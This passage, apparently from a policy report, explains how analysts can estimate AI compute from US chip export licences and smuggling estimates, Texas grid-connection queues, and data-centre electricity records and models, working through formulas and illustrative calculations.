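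An independent US laboratory must test chips from each shipment before it leaves and certify their performance. The lab may test only a sample, which it chooses itself. The certificate doesn't have to state how many chips are in the shipment. Certificates would show how many shipments were ready and when, but an analyst would still need export filings for the quantities. Those filings should exist for every lawful shipment under the new policy, because the policy covers only exports from the United States. BIS still applies a presumption of denial to chips that would reach China from a third country.

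For any one product, the 50% cap on sales to China, which also covers Macau, means:

$$C \leq 0.5 \times D$$

$C$ is the total exported to China and Macau, and $D$ is the total shipped to customers in the United States for use there, counted from when the chip first went on sale. The rule's introduction measures both in units of the product and its legal text measures them in TPP, but the two measures give the same result for a single chip model.

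BIS needs $D$ to enforce the cap, but no routine government record contains it, so the rule requires applicants to report it. If Nvidia reported shipping 1,000,000 H200s to US customers for use in the United States, up to 500,000 could go to China. But if 100,000 of the chips shipped to US customers ended up in data centres abroad, the correct figure for $D$ would be 900,000, and the cap would be 450,000. Nvidia might not know where the chips ended up, since it often sells to server makers that sell to someone else.

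BIS says it will routinely check applicants' figures by whatever methods it considers appropriate. It could compare them with the tariff declarations for H200s imported for use in the United States, but this would be only a partial check, because the declarations began in January 2026 and $D$ goes back to the first sale. BIS would also have to add up exports by every company that sells the chip, since both the manufacturer and server makers could apply for licences.

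$D$ may be the most valuable number in the file for an analyst, because domestic sales are otherwise hard to observe. Two applications for the same chip would also show how many were sold domestically between the two dates. If the reported total was 1,000,000 in March and 1,060,000 in September, US customers received 60,000 in between. However, this works only for older chips. Nvidia's B200 and B300 are above the performance limit, so exporters have little reason to report domestic sales of them.

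BIS expects the rule to bring in about 100 more applications a year. That is few compared with the 37,943 it received in 2023, but staff will have to review supply data, security plans and a list of certain remote users for each one. The part of BIS that handles licensing had 218 funded positions in 2024, according to GAO, one more than in 2013. Applications rose 53% between 2013 and 2023, from roughly 114 per position to 174, and the same staff also write regulations and negotiate with other countries. BIS as a whole grew from 403 positions to 585, but most of the new ones went to enforcement and to an office that deals with foreign technology in US networks. Producing statistics on AI compute would probably compete with licensing for staff time unless Congress funded it separately.

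### New licences for five countries, fewer for the UAE

On November 19, 2026, the United States began requiring licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) cites a higher-than-normal risk that chips sent to these countries will end up elsewhere. The Commerce Secretary can add more countries after consulting other officials. The same rule restricts chips for overseas data centres that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies.

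Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the five-country requirement doesn't apply if the recipient or its ultimate parent is based in the United States, provided the company making the shipment reports it. Chips for an American cloud company's data centre in Malaysia would therefore appear in a report, while chips for a Malaysian company would appear in a licence, so an analyst needs both to get a total for Malaysia. The reports could be the better source if they cover completed shipments, since licences show only what was permitted.

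BIS had moved in the opposite direction in July. The Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) lists the UAE recipients that can now receive advanced chips without a licence. They include UAE government agencies, the Emirati AI companies G42 and Core42, and eight US companies with their subsidiaries, among them Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. These recipients don't need a licence exception either, according to Covington's *US Department of Commerce Grants the UAE Additional License Exception Eligibility* (2026). Other buyers in the UAE still need licences.

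BIS expects the UAE change to reduce applications by about 50 a year. Those are a tiny share of all applications, but they could cover a large share of the UAE's accelerators, because the approved recipients include some of the world's biggest buyers. Exporters still have to file a record when they ship chips from the United States to the UAE. But the rule has no reporting condition like November's, so chips that go straight from an Asian factory to an approved recipient may leave no US record.

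### How rule changes break the series

Each of these changes alters the number of licences even if the same chips go to the same buyers. So did several earlier ones:

| Date | Change | Likely effect on licensing if trade stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Companies based in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country need licences wherever they operate | More licensing outside those countries |
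| April 2025 | The H20 needs a licence for China | More applications |
| May 2025 | BIS stops enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule | Unclear |
| January 2026 | Case-by-case review for H200-class chips | More applications and approvals |
| July 2026 | Approved UAE recipients no longer need licences | Less licensing for the UAE |
| November 2026 | Five more countries need licences | More licensing for those countries |

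The May 2025 change is the hardest to interpret. The AI Diffusion Rule had moved the 2023 requirement to a different part of the regulations (Holland & Knight, 2026), so when BIS stopped enforcing the rule, companies asked whether that requirement still applied. A year later, BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirmed that it did. Some exporters may have stopped applying in the meantime, so a dip in licences during that year could mean fewer shipments or just fewer applications.

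An example shows how misleading the raw series could be. Suppose the UAE receives 35,000 accelerators a year, of which 30,000 go to recipients that BIS approved in July. Malaysia receives 40,000, of which 25,000 go to US companies. Suppose also that nothing about this trade changes and that none of the buyers is based in China.

| | Before July 2026 rule | After November 2026 rule |
|---|---|---|
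| UAE, licensed | 35,000 | 5,000 |
| Malaysia, licensed | 0 | 15,000 |
| Total licensed | 35,000 | 20,000 |
| Actual shipments | 75,000 | 75,000 |

The licensed total falls by 43% while shipments stay the same. Adding the reports on US companies in Malaysia brings the second total to 45,000, an apparent increase of 29% that is just as wrong.

One remedy is to count only the chips and recipients that needed a licence throughout the period. In this example, that leaves 5,000 accelerators in both years, which is consistent but covers very little of the trade. Export filings seem better as the main series, since exporters submit them whether or not a shipment needs a licence. Licences would then supply details that filings lack, such as the exact chip and its end use. Tracking shipments that never pass through the United States would still require another source.

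### What licences can't cover

The largest omission from export licence records is domestic sales in the United States, which need no export licence. Most buyers in Europe and Japan don't need licences either. Chips that Huawei and Cambricon sell inside China don't appear in US licence files, so even a complete set of files would cover only part of China's total AI compute.

Licence records also miss smuggled chips, which may be a large part of China's total. Epoch AI estimates that 660,000 H100-equivalents had reached China in violation of US export controls by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about 3% of the world's AI compute but about a third of China's. An analyst who counted only China's legal imports and domestic production would get roughly 1.2 million H100-equivalents, when the true total might be closer to 1.9 million.

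The estimate combines two approaches. The first estimates how many chips were diverted from legitimate supply chains. Epoch AI collected allegations from indictments and news investigations in 2024 and 2025, which totalled almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. It reduced this number because some allegations may be false and some of the chips may never have reached China, then scaled the result up to account for undetected cases.

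The second approach is based on resale inside China. It multiplies the number of sellers by the number of chips each sells in a year, then adds an allowance for chips that bypass these sellers. The evidence comes from journalists who interviewed sellers and saw contracts or the chips themselves. For 2024, Epoch AI assumes there were between 38 and 150 sellers. It generally assumes that each sells between about 200 and 12,000 chips a year, and this spread explains much of the width of the range below.

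| Approach | Median (H100-equivalents) | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Diversion | 530,000 | 180,000 to 1.6 million |
| Resale | 700,000 | 230,000 to 2.3 million |
| Combined | 660,000 | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

The diversion estimate depends heavily on two unproven cases, which together make up about 90% of the alleged total. Supermicro employees face US charges of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia chips, which Epoch AI converts to about 141,000 H100-equivalents. Megaspeed accounts for another 111,000, based on the gap between its reported imports and the roughly 86,000 chips Nvidia catalogued at its sites. To allow for the lack of proof, Epoch AI lets the Megaspeed figure fall as low as zero in its simulations.

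The detection rate matters even more. In its central case, Epoch AI assumes that about 25% of diverted compute has been detected, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. Its range is 10% to 80%, although a note in the same report puts the upper end at 60%. All else equal, a 10% rate implies eight times as much smuggling as an 80% rate.

The combined interval may also be too narrow. Averaging the two approaches reduces the spread, which makes sense if their errors are independent, but both rely on some of the same cases and news reports. For a similar reason, agreement with other estimates is only weak support. ChinaTalk, a publication on Chinese technology, estimated 452,000 H100-equivalents, but it started from an earlier estimate by the Center for a New American Security that Epoch AI's resale model also builds on. Still, the alleged cases alone are large enough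 that assuming no smuggling would almost certainly be worse than using Epoch AI's median.

BIS could improve on this by choosing some of its post-shipment checks at random. Suppose it checked 100 randomly chosen shipments of licensed accelerators and found chips missing from five. It could then estimate that chips were missing from about 5% of all licensed shipments, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 2% to 11%. Checks on high-risk buyers may catch more violations, but they can't support an estimate like this. The random sample would still miss chips exported without a licence, which after the July change include lawful shipments to approved recipients in the UAE.

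## Forecasting new data centres from grid connection requests

Grid connection requests are a good source on data centre buildout because developers usually ask for electricity before they order chips, while customs entries and export licences mostly cover chips already ordered. However, many of the proposed projects will never be built. The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which runs the grid in most of the state, had received requests for more than 438 gigawatts (GW) from large electricity users by mid-2026 (ERCOT, 2026). Nearly 90% of the requests came from data centres. The most power the Texas grid has ever supplied at one time is 85.5 GW, so the analyst has to estimate how much of the queue will turn into running data centres, and when.

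### The record at each stage

In Texas, a site that needs 75 megawatts (MW) or more counts as a large load. Its developer applies to the local transmission utility, and the application triggers studies of whether the grid can serve the site reliably (ERCOT, 2025). Each later step creates a separate record.

| Stage | Record | Main holder | What the public can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enquiry | Information form | Utility and ERCOT | Total megawatts with no studies submitted |
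| Study | Grid studies and a technical model of the site | Utility and ERCOT | Total megawatts under review or past it |
| Agreement | Signed contract, financial security, proof of control over the land | Utility | Little, apart from totals that some utilities give investors |
| Approval to energise | ERCOT's permission to draw power | ERCOT | Total megawatts, by zone and type of project |
| Observed load | Measured demand | ERCOT | Total peak demand |

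ERCOT isn't a government agency, but the Public Utility Commission of Texas (PUCT) oversees it. The state can direct ERCOT to collect more information, as the governor did in August 2026.

ERCOT publishes totals but no details of individual sites. *439 gigawatts are waiting. 3.9 are live*, published by lli-radar, an independent website that compiles ERCOT's figures, attributes this to a market rule that allows ERCOT to publish only aggregate megawatts. Private lists identify some of the sites. The Texas Tribune combined its own research with data from two tracking companies and found at least 248 planned data centres, but had power estimates for fewer than half. ERCOT received 423 large-load requests in the fifteen months to March 2026 alone. Some of those are duplicates or factories, but others are probably unannounced data centres.

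### The Texas funnel

ERCOT's April 2026 report divides the queue by stage. Data Center Frontier's *ERCOT Puts Texas AI Megawatts to the Test* gives the figures:

| Stage | GW | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| No studies submitted | 321.0 | 72.0% |
| Under ERCOT review | 93.7 | 21.0% |
| Met planning requirements, not yet approved to energise | 22.0 | 4.9% |
| Approved to energise, not operating | 3.2 | 0.7% |
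| Operating | 5.9 | 1.3% |
| Total | 445.8 | |

ERCOT's *Large Load Interconnection Status Update* (2026) gives another figure for operating load, 3.9 GW, which is the sum of each site's highest demand in a single month. The 5.9 GW figure appears to use each site's highest demand ever. The all-time peak seems better for estimating installed equipment, since a site that once drew 300 MW probably still has the hardware to do so. The 5.9 GW and 3.2 GW figures add up to almost exactly the 9,042 MW that the update lists as approved to energise, so the 3.2 GW may include unused capacity at sites that are already running.

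ERCOT's total can also jump for clerical reasons. By lli-radar's count, it grew from 38.1 GW in September 2022 to 439 GW in May 2026, and 172 GW of that growth appeared in one step in March 2026. Most of that step came from 137 requests, worth about 140 GW, that ERCOT had received earlier and was still processing. The date of each request, where available, is therefore a better guide to growth than the date ERCOT added it to the total.

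Estimates of the data-centre share also vary. The Texas Tribune reports that data centres make up about 70% of large-load projects, while ERCOT's figure is close to 90%. The lower figure is probably a share of projects and the higher one a share of megawatts, since data centres tend to be bigger than other large-load projects.

### Turning the queue into a forecast

In April 2026 ERCOT published a preliminary forecast of 367.8 GW of peak demand in 2032, with more than 250 GW of it from large projects. ERCOT itself considers the forecast wrong, according to The Texas Tribune, because so many data centres request connections prematurely. A more realistic forecast allows for duplicates, failed projects and delays:

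$$F_t = L_0 + \sum_i q_i \times (1 - d_i) \times c_i \times r_{i,t}$$

$F_t$ is the load operating at date $t$, and $L_0$ is the load operating now. For each stage $i$, $q_i$ is the capacity in the queue, $d_i$ is the share that duplicates other requests, $c_i$ is the share of the remainder that developers eventually complete, and $r_{i,t}$ is the share of completed capacity that is running by date $t$.

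Duplicate requests arise because a request costs little compared with a data centre. A developer who wants one 500 MW campus might apply at four sites and keep whichever gets power first. The queue then contains 2,000 MW of requests for a 500 MW project. Two developers competing for the same tenant might also apply separately, which is harder to spot because the applicants' names differ. Someone with access to the project files could match requests by parent company, end customer, size and start date, then count only one from each group. But large companies do build several similar campuses, so they would need to check each match with the developer. Outsiders can't match projects, so they have to assume a duplication rate.

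An analyst can estimate the completion rate by dividing today's operating load of 5.9 GW by the 38.1 GW in the queue in September 2022, which gives 15%. Dividing by the whole current queue gives 1.3%, but most of those requests are too recent for anyone to have built the site. The 15% estimate is still rough because some operating sites applied after September 2022, and it may be too high for today's queue if newer requests are more speculative. Duplicate requests also count as failures in this rate, so an analyst who uses it shouldn't subtract them separately.

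The proper method is to follow every request from a given year until the developer finishes the project or withdraws, which requires project-level records. Data Center Frontier reports that ERCOT considered using a historical "realization rate" in its forecast but recommended relying instead on projects that qualify for its new group study.

Construction and the gradual growth of demand at large sites both cause delays. In August 2026, 17 data centres and cryptocurrency mines had cleared every step except ERCOT's final approval (ERCOT, 2026). Their combined peak demand is 6.6 GW, but they will take about five years to reach it, adding only 1.3 GW a year if they grow evenly. Requested start dates are a poor guide to when demand will arrive. *Large Load Update* (Henry) reports that when the queue held a little over 200 GW, most projects were aiming to start by the second quarter of 2028.

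The example below applies the formula to the April 2026 funnel. The duplicate, completion and timing rates are illustrative, because ERCOT doesn't publish measured rates by stage.

| Stage | Queue (GW) | Duplicates | Completed (low / central / high) | Running by end of 2030, if completed | Central addition by 2030 (GW) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved, not operating | 3.2 | 0% | 80% / 90% / 100% | 100% | 2.9 |
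| Met planning requirements | 22.0 | 10% | 40% / 60% / 80% | 80% | 9.5 |
| Under review | 93.7 | 30% | 10% / 20% / 30% | 40% | 5.2 |
| No studies submitted | 321.0 | 50% | 1% / 3% / 10% | 10% | 0.5 |

Adding the 5.9 GW already operating gives these totals:

| Case | End of 2030 (GW) | Eventually (GW) |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 17.6 | 24.5 |
| Central | 24.0 | 38.6 |
| High | 31.2 | 60.7 |

Most of the uncertainty in the 2030 forecast comes from projects midway through the connection process. Going from the low to the high completion rate adds 6.3 GW for projects that have met planning requirements and 5.2 GW for those under review. It adds only 1.4 GW for projects with no studies, because so few of them could be running by 2030.

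In the longer run, the forecast depends most on the projects with no studies. Each extra percentage point in their completion rate adds 1.6 GW, so raising it from 3% to 10% adds about 11 GW, more than all the load ERCOT had approved to energise by April 2026. Forecasters can therefore make a moderately useful forecast for 2030 without knowing how speculative these requests are, but probably not for 2035.

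These totals include cryptocurrency mines and factories, and they measure power for whole sites, including cooling. To estimate the number of accelerators, an analyst would have to subtract the mines, the factories and the power not used for computing, then decide how much of the rest is for AI.

### Checking the forecast

ERCOT's quarterly stability assessments offer a shorter-range check. A large load must go through one before it can draw power, about five to eight months before its planned start. ERCOT expected six loads totalling about 2.0 GW in the August 2026 assessment and considered another 17, totalling about 6.9 GW, potentially eligible for November's. A further 6.6 GW lacked only final approval, bringing the total to 15.4 GW. If all of this came from the 22 GW that had met planning requirements in April, 70% of that group was already near the end of the process. That would make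 the high completion rate of 80% more plausible than the low one of 40%.

AEP Texas, a single utility, reports 41 GW of contracted new load through 2030, which is more than the high case for the whole state in that year. Data centres and cryptocurrency customers account for 88% of it. The rates above may understate how many projects under review will be built. But 41 GW is about seven times all the large load now operating in Texas, and AEP says the timing depends on available resources, so it is unlikely that all of it will arrive by 2030.

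### Reforms that change the record

Texas Senate Bill 6, passed in 2025, required regulators to write connection standards for loads of 75 MW or more. These include financial and disclosure requirements, according to The Energy Mag's *Texas Regulators Approve ERCOT Batch Process for AI Data Center Power Requests* (2026). Developers entering ERCOT's new process with projects that have not yet been studied must disclose substantially similar requests, which is the information an analyst needs to remove duplicates. They also report on permits, backup generation and how they plan to buy power.

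The new process, which the PUCT approved in June 2026, studies projects in groups. Under the old system, ERCOT assessed them one at a time, and each new project could invalidate the studies of others nearby. The first group, called Batch Zero, has three categories:

- Base load keeps the capacity that earlier studies gave it.
- Studied load may get all the capacity it requested, part of it, or none until a later batch.
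- Excluded load has to wait for a later batch.

These categories should eventually give better estimates of completion rates than the old stages do. The supporting documents could be even more useful. Depending on how a project enters the batch, its developer must attest that it has a confirmed end customer, a binding construction contract, and arrangements for equipment that takes at least 18 months to arrive. ERCOT may ask for the contracts, purchase orders and delivery schedules as proof. A delivery schedule would give an analyst a much better estimate of the start date than the original request does.

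The financial requirement is a weaker filter. Enverus, an energy data company, puts the security at $50,000 per megawatt, which is $25 million for a 500 MW site. That would deter a speculator with no funding, but a large technology company could easily afford it for several sites while it decides where to build.

Early figures for Batch Zero vary widely. Bracewell (2026), a law firm, says developers submitted about 205 GW, and Utility Dive reports that about 300 data centres were going through the process in August. Enverus had estimated that 55 projects totalling 21.7 GW would get in. The Houston utility CenterPoint alone expected about 14 GW of its load to be eligible, according to *CenterPoint says 14 GW likely eligible for Texas’ ‘Batch Zero’ large-load interconnection* (Walton, 2026). Enverus's estimate may look closer once ERCOT has disqualified the weaker applicants. But its full list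 contained only 197 projects, fewer than the roughly 300 data centres in the process, which shows that a private tracker can miss many projects.

ERCOT sent utilities its provisional classifications of projects on September 3. ERCOT's *Batch Zero Conditional Classification issued to Transmission and/or Distribution Service Providers* (2026) notes that some projects submitted as already energised did not qualify as such. Even projects labelled "operating" therefore need checking against measured demand.

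Governor Greg Abbott added a further delay on August 3 by ordering an audit of every data centre in the connection process. ERCOT stopped approving large data centres to draw power until the audit finishes. It is due to file the results on December 10, 2026, and will disqualify projects that fail or don't respond. If it removes many projects, the queue could shrink sharply while construction continues as before. *Texas Audit Could Delay 49.8 GW of Data Center Load* (Patel, 2026) takes its headline figure from the research company BNEF. The figure is about twice the central forecast for 2030 above, so it presumably includes many projects that would have been late or failed anyway.

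The US Energy Department has argued for a way to "continuously track" whether each project that applies for a grid connection enters service or is delayed, reduced or cancelled. It made the argument in an October 2026 filing to the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission about PJM, the grid operator for a group of mostly eastern states. Howland (2026), in *DOE presses PJM on ratepayer protections from large load costs*, reports that the aim is to charge the cost of new power plants to the customers responsible for them. Analysts could use the same records to measure completion rates and delays. If every grid operator used a common project number, analysts could also identify developers who apply for the same data centre in several states.

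### Sites outside the queue

Some data centres avoid the queue by generating their own electricity. Enverus identifies 23 such projects in Texas, totalling about 12 GW. That is more than all the large load ERCOT had approved by April 2026, though many of the 23 may not be running yet.

Other sites combine their own power with a grid connection. One in Abilene plans to use grid power, gas generators and batteries to reach 1,200 MW, according to The Texas Tribune. Batch Zero encourages this by letting a site's own generation offset the grid capacity it needs. If a 1,000 MW campus builds 600 MW of generation and requests 400 MW from the grid, a forecast based on the request alone misses 60% of the site's power. Batch Zero also lets developers connect sooner if ERCOT can cut their power when the local grid is under strain. Sites that accept this may install all their chips but run them for fewer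 hours.

Smaller data centres are also missing from the large-load queue. An April 2026 snapshot listed 157 planned data centres and cryptocurrency mines between 25 and 75 MW, with a combined demand of 8.8 GW. ERCOT has asked utilities to update that list for its audit.

To find sites that generate all their own power, an analyst could start with air-quality permits, which gas turbines generally need. Some of those sites may apply for a grid connection later, so the analyst should match the permits to grid connection requests by address to avoid counting a site twice.

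## Measuring the electricity data centres use

Electricity records show how much power a running data centre draws, rather than how much its developer requested in a grid connection application. They are useful for estimating the hardware in operation because uninstalled chips use no electricity. The United States has no metered national total for data centres, so the standard figure comes from a model. *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (2026), by Smith, Hubbard and colleagues at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, estimates that data centres used 192 terawatt-hours (TWh) in 2024, or 4.7% of the country's electricity.

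### What utility sales reports show

The federal statistics come mostly from ten surveys run by the Energy Information Administration (EIA). EIA (2025) lists the respondents as companies that produce, transmit, deliver or sell electricity, so customers don't report. The most relevant survey is Form EIA-861, on which utilities report each year how much electricity they sold in each state to residential, commercial, industrial and transportation customers.

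Data centres mostly fall in the commercial class because the classes depend on what a customer does. Factories, farms and mines are industrial, while businesses that provide services are commercial. A data centre makes no physical goods, so its electricity is counted with that of offices and shops. *Data center electricity use on the rise* (OK Energy Today, 2026) shows that EIA's projections also put servers and their cooling in the commercial sector. Some utilities instead sort business customers by the size of their demand, so a few large data centres probably end up in the industrial class.

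An analyst can still estimate how much electricity new data centres use from the growth in commercial electricity sales. Connecticut General Assembly (2025) cites an EIA finding that this growth came mainly from a few states, such as Virginia, between 2019 and 2023. If a state's commercial sales rise from 40 TWh to 55 TWh over five years, while sales in similar states with few data centres rise by 2%, new data centres probably account for about 14 TWh, because 2% growth would have brought the state's sales to only 40.8 TWh. But if the state's offices and shops cut their use by 5%, the estimate should be 17 TWh. The method measures only growth, so the analyst needs another source for data centres that were already running.

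A new law should improve Form EIA-861. President Trump signed the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act on December 3, 2026, according to the White House's *President Trump Signs Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act into Law* (2026). A Taiwanese news report, 商傳媒's *美國擬普查資料中心用電 規模逾 1 百萬瓦設施全納管* (2026), says the act requires EIA to change the form to cover computing loads. Fortune's *Data centers went from 3% of Oregon's power use to 23%* (2026), written while the Senate was still considering the bill, also describes a requirement to measure data-centre electricity explicitly.

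This could be a large gain for little effort, since utilities already meter and bill these customers. But much depends on how the form defines "computing loads", which might include cryptocurrency mines. Unless utilities reported those separately, the series would be a poor guide to AI. The form would also miss electricity that data centres generate for themselves.

### Utility filings

Utilities often give state regulators more detail than they give EIA. They file long-term demand forecasts, requests to raise prices, and contracts or special rates for large customers. Regulators want to know how much of the demand comes from data centres because they decide who pays for new lines and power plants. But every state has its own formats and timetable, so an analyst would have to build a national total one utility at a time. Utilities also often redact customers' names and contract terms.

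In some states the results are good enough to use. Fortune reports that analyses for the state of Oregon, by the consultancy ECOnorthwest and the University of Virginia, estimated that data centres used about 3% of the state's electricity in 2015 and 23% in 2025. The analyses also associated data centres with about 96% of the growth in the state's electricity sales between 2020 and 2025. Dominion Energy, the largest seller of electricity in Virginia, told investors that data centres bought 28% of the electricity its Virginia subsidiary sold in 2025. Dominion can evidently separate these customers in its accounts, even though the federal form doesn't require it to.

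US federal regulators recently approved a proposal for utilities in the PJM region to report customers of 50 megawatts (MW) or more to a large-load register, 商傳媒 reports. The register may add to existing records of data centres' electricity use. PJM includes northern Virginia, which has the country's biggest cluster of data centres. A 50 MW threshold would include most large AI campuses but miss many ordinary data centres.

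### Generator reports and air permits

Form EIA-861 counts electricity that utilities sell, so estimating the power a site generates for itself (behind-the-meter power) requires records about the generators. Power plant owners report each generator's location, fuel and capacity to EIA, which also publishes a monthly inventory that includes planned generators. EIA's *New U.S. electric generating capacity expected to reach a record high* (2026) used that inventory to find that developers planned to add 86 gigawatts (GW) of generating capacity in 2026.

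Most of that capacity will presumably serve ordinary customers, so analysts can learn little about data centres from the total. The inventory is more useful for individual sites, where an analyst can match a generator's address or owner to a known campus. EIA's generator form has traditionally applied to plants of at least 1 MW that connect to the grid, so a campus that runs entirely on its own turbines might not appear.

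Air permits can fill some of this gap, because generators can need one whether or not the site is connected to the grid. State or local agencies issue most of these permits, and many post the applications online. An application typically lists every unit with its fuel, rated capacity and maximum hours or emissions. The limit on hours helps distinguish a site's main power supply from its backup. A turbine permitted to run all year is probably a main source, while an emergency diesel engine may be limited to a few hundred hours.

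Like an export licence, a permit sets a maximum. Suppose a data centre has a permit to run ten 16 MW turbines all year. At full power, they would produce 1.4 TWh. If two are spares and the other eight average 90% of their capacity, the site uses about 1.0 TWh. Reports of actual emissions or fuel use, which larger polluters usually have to file, would narrow the estimate.

Permits can also lag behind construction. In July 2025 the health department of Shelby County, Tennessee, gave xAI a permit for 15 turbines at its Memphis data centre. The Southern Environmental Law Center, an advocacy group, had counted about 35 there in aerial images that spring. An analyst relying on the permit would have missed more than half of them, though some were temporary.

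Backup engines offer a rough check on the electricity use of sites that buy from the grid. Operators usually install enough of them to carry the whole site, so a permit for forty 3 MW engines suggests a maximum load somewhat below 120 MW. This estimates the load the site was designed for, which a new building may take years to reach.

### EIA's new survey

EIA could avoid much of this indirect estimation by asking data centres how much electricity they use. The Congressional Research Service's *Data Centers and Their Energy Consumption* (2026) reports that only nine of the 50 data centres in an earlier EIA pilot responded. That response rate is too low to support a national estimate, especially if operators with unusual energy use were less likely to respond.

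The agency began again on March 25, 2026, with three voluntary pilots. EIA (2026) identified 196 companies with data centres in Texas, Washington state, and the Northern Virginia and Washington, DC area. It used web questionnaires in the two states and interviews in the Virginia and DC area, and asked each company about at least one site. The 196 is the number of companies it approached, not the number of data centres or replies.

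In an April letter to Senator Elizabeth Warren, EIA (2026) set out what the pilots would ask:

- annual electricity use
- on-site generation
- the type, age and floor area of the data centre
- cooling systems
- power usage effectiveness (PUE), which is total energy use divided by the energy used by computing equipment
- "server metrics", which the letter doesn't define

EIA gave each location its own subset of the questions, so no company had to answer all of them. The letter also committed EIA to running a second round in at least three more states and finishing both rounds by September 30, 2026. According to the letter, the pilot data would not be official statistics, though EIA could use them in research reports.

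On November 27, EIA proposed a permanent annual survey, Form EIA-872. It would cover data centres designed for at least 1 MW of computing equipment, and EIA expects about 1,400 respondents, according to Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026). The first survey would run in 2027 and collect data for the previous year. A campus whose buildings share power and cooling would also have to report, according to 商傳媒. The threshold should exclude very little AI hardware, because a rack of 72 Nvidia Blackwell GPUs draws roughly 130 kilowatts and eight such racks would reach 1 MW.

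Voltgrid News found that the proposal notice doesn't list the questions or say whether companies must respond. It also found no published results from the pilots. EIA planned for a mandatory survey in its April letter, so a mandatory form seems more likely than not. Public comments close on January 26, 2027, and the form then needs approval from the White House budget office.

EIA estimates that respondents would spend 12,200 hours in total on the survey, or almost nine hours each, which is enough time to report more than an annual electricity bill. For measuring AI compute, the best addition would be the number and model of accelerators at each site. Failing that, separate electricity figures for AI servers would help a lot, because a site's total also includes web hosting and storage. EIA would collect the answers under a confidentiality pledge and publish only totals.

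### Berkeley Lab's model

Until the survey produces results, the main US figures will come from models. Berkeley Lab's is a bottom-up model, which means that it adds up the electricity used by each kind of equipment:

$$E = \text{PUE} \times \sum_j N_j \times W_j \times 8{,}760$$

$E$ is annual electricity use, $N_j$ is the number of devices of type $j$ that are switched on, $W_j$ is their average power draw, and 8,760 is the number of hours in a year. The devices include servers, storage and networking equipment. Multiplying by PUE adds cooling and other building loads. The model leaves out cryptocurrency mining.

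The numbers of devices come from shipment data, mainly from the market research company IDC, and assumptions about how long equipment lasts. The average power draw depends on a server's rated power, its idle power and how heavily it is used. None of these inputs come from utility meters, so even the 2024 figure is an estimate of how much electricity the equipment should have used.

For 2030, Smith and colleagues give a reference case of 649 TWh, or 11.8% of US electricity, within a range of 521 to 843 TWh. Changing one assumption at a time shows where the uncertainty comes from:

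| Scenario | Change from the reference case | 2030 electricity (TWh) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference case | None | 649 | |
| Consolidated deployment | 15% fewer accelerators | 578 | −10.8% |
| High ASIC | 15% more custom AI chips | 664 | +2.4% |
| Low accelerator lifetime | Accelerators last four years, not five | 590 | −9.1% |
| High inference energy | Servers that run finished AI models work harder and use more power when idle | 782 | +20.6% |
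| Combined low | Lowest value of every assumption | 521 | −19.6% |
| Combined high | Highest value of every assumption | 843 | +29.9% |

The high inference energy scenario matters most for counting chips. It raises idle power from 20% to 30% of rated power, and average utilisation in 2030 from 20% to 30%. If power rises linearly from idle to full load, a server's average draw increases from 36% to 51% of its rated power. Electricity use is 133 TWh higher than in the reference case with the same equipment installed, so an analyst who inferred 20% more hardware from the higher figure would be wrong.

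The shipment data also have problems. Analysts estimate shipments by dividing estimated revenue from accelerator sales by average prices, much as one would with customs values. Across successive datasets, the number of accelerators expected to ship in 2030 has fallen by as much as half, while revenue forecasts have risen. The number fell partly because IDC now forecasts high-end GPUs as equivalents of Nvidia's B300. Berkeley Lab also lowered its estimates for earlier years, partly because the reported GPU shipments for 2023 and 2024 had been revised down.

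IDC also has no US figure for custom AI chips such as Google's TPUs, so the reference case assumes that every one shipped worldwide goes to the United States. Google rents out TPUs in Taiwan, the Netherlands and other places, so this is certainly too high, though nobody seems to know by how much.

Berkeley Lab's electricity figures rely on shipment or sales data, so they can't independently check chip estimates that rely on the same kind of data. If IDC overcounts accelerators by 20%, an analyst who converts the modelled electricity back into chips will reproduce much of that error, so agreement between the two estimates would be very little evidence that either is correct.

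Agreement with other forecasts deserves some caution for the same reason. The International Energy Agency used a broadly similar method in early 2025 and estimated about 430 TWh for 2030, a third less than Berkeley Lab's reference case, mostly because it used different shipment forecasts. The Electric Power Research Institute's range of 390 to 800 TWh is wide enough to include both.

The model's scenarios also assume that the equipment can get power. Berkeley Lab calculates that the reference case needs 148 GW of grid connections if data centres use half of their connected capacity on average. Developers have requested about three times that much in Texas alone, but a shortage of power lines or turbines could still hold consumption below the reference case's 649 TWh.

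### The Harvard-led study of 403 sites

A Harvard-led team catalogued 403 hyperscale data centres, the very large facilities that mostly serve cloud and AI companies, and estimated their electricity use from their power capacity. The study, published in *Nature Sustainability* in November 2026, put the total at roughly 82 TWh a year, about 2% of US electricity, according to Fortune.

An earlier manuscript, by Guidi, Dominici and colleagues, in *Assessing the Carbon Emissions of United States Hyperscale Data Centers*, explains the method in more detail. The team combined private and public data on sites that operated between May 2024 and April 2025, and used satellite images to check them. It then assumed that every site ran at 66.3% of its capacity on average. With an average capacity of about 40 MW per site, this gives:

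$$403 \times 40 \text{ MW} \times 8{,}760 \text{ hours} \times 0.663 \approx 94 \text{ TWh}$$

The published total is about 12% lower than the manuscript's. The result depends heavily on the utilisation rate, which satellites can't observe. With the manuscript's capacities, a rate of 50% would give about 71 TWh and a rate of 80% would give about 113 TWh.

The study's 82 TWh and Berkeley Lab's 192 TWh don't conflict, because Berkeley Lab's figure includes smaller data centres and company server rooms. The study probably also misses some hyperscale sites, since it included only those the team could verify. Its 142 sites in Virginia account for about 15% of the state's electricity sales, well below Dominion's 28%. Dominion's figure covers a different year and only its own sales, but the gap is large enough to suggest a substantial undercount.

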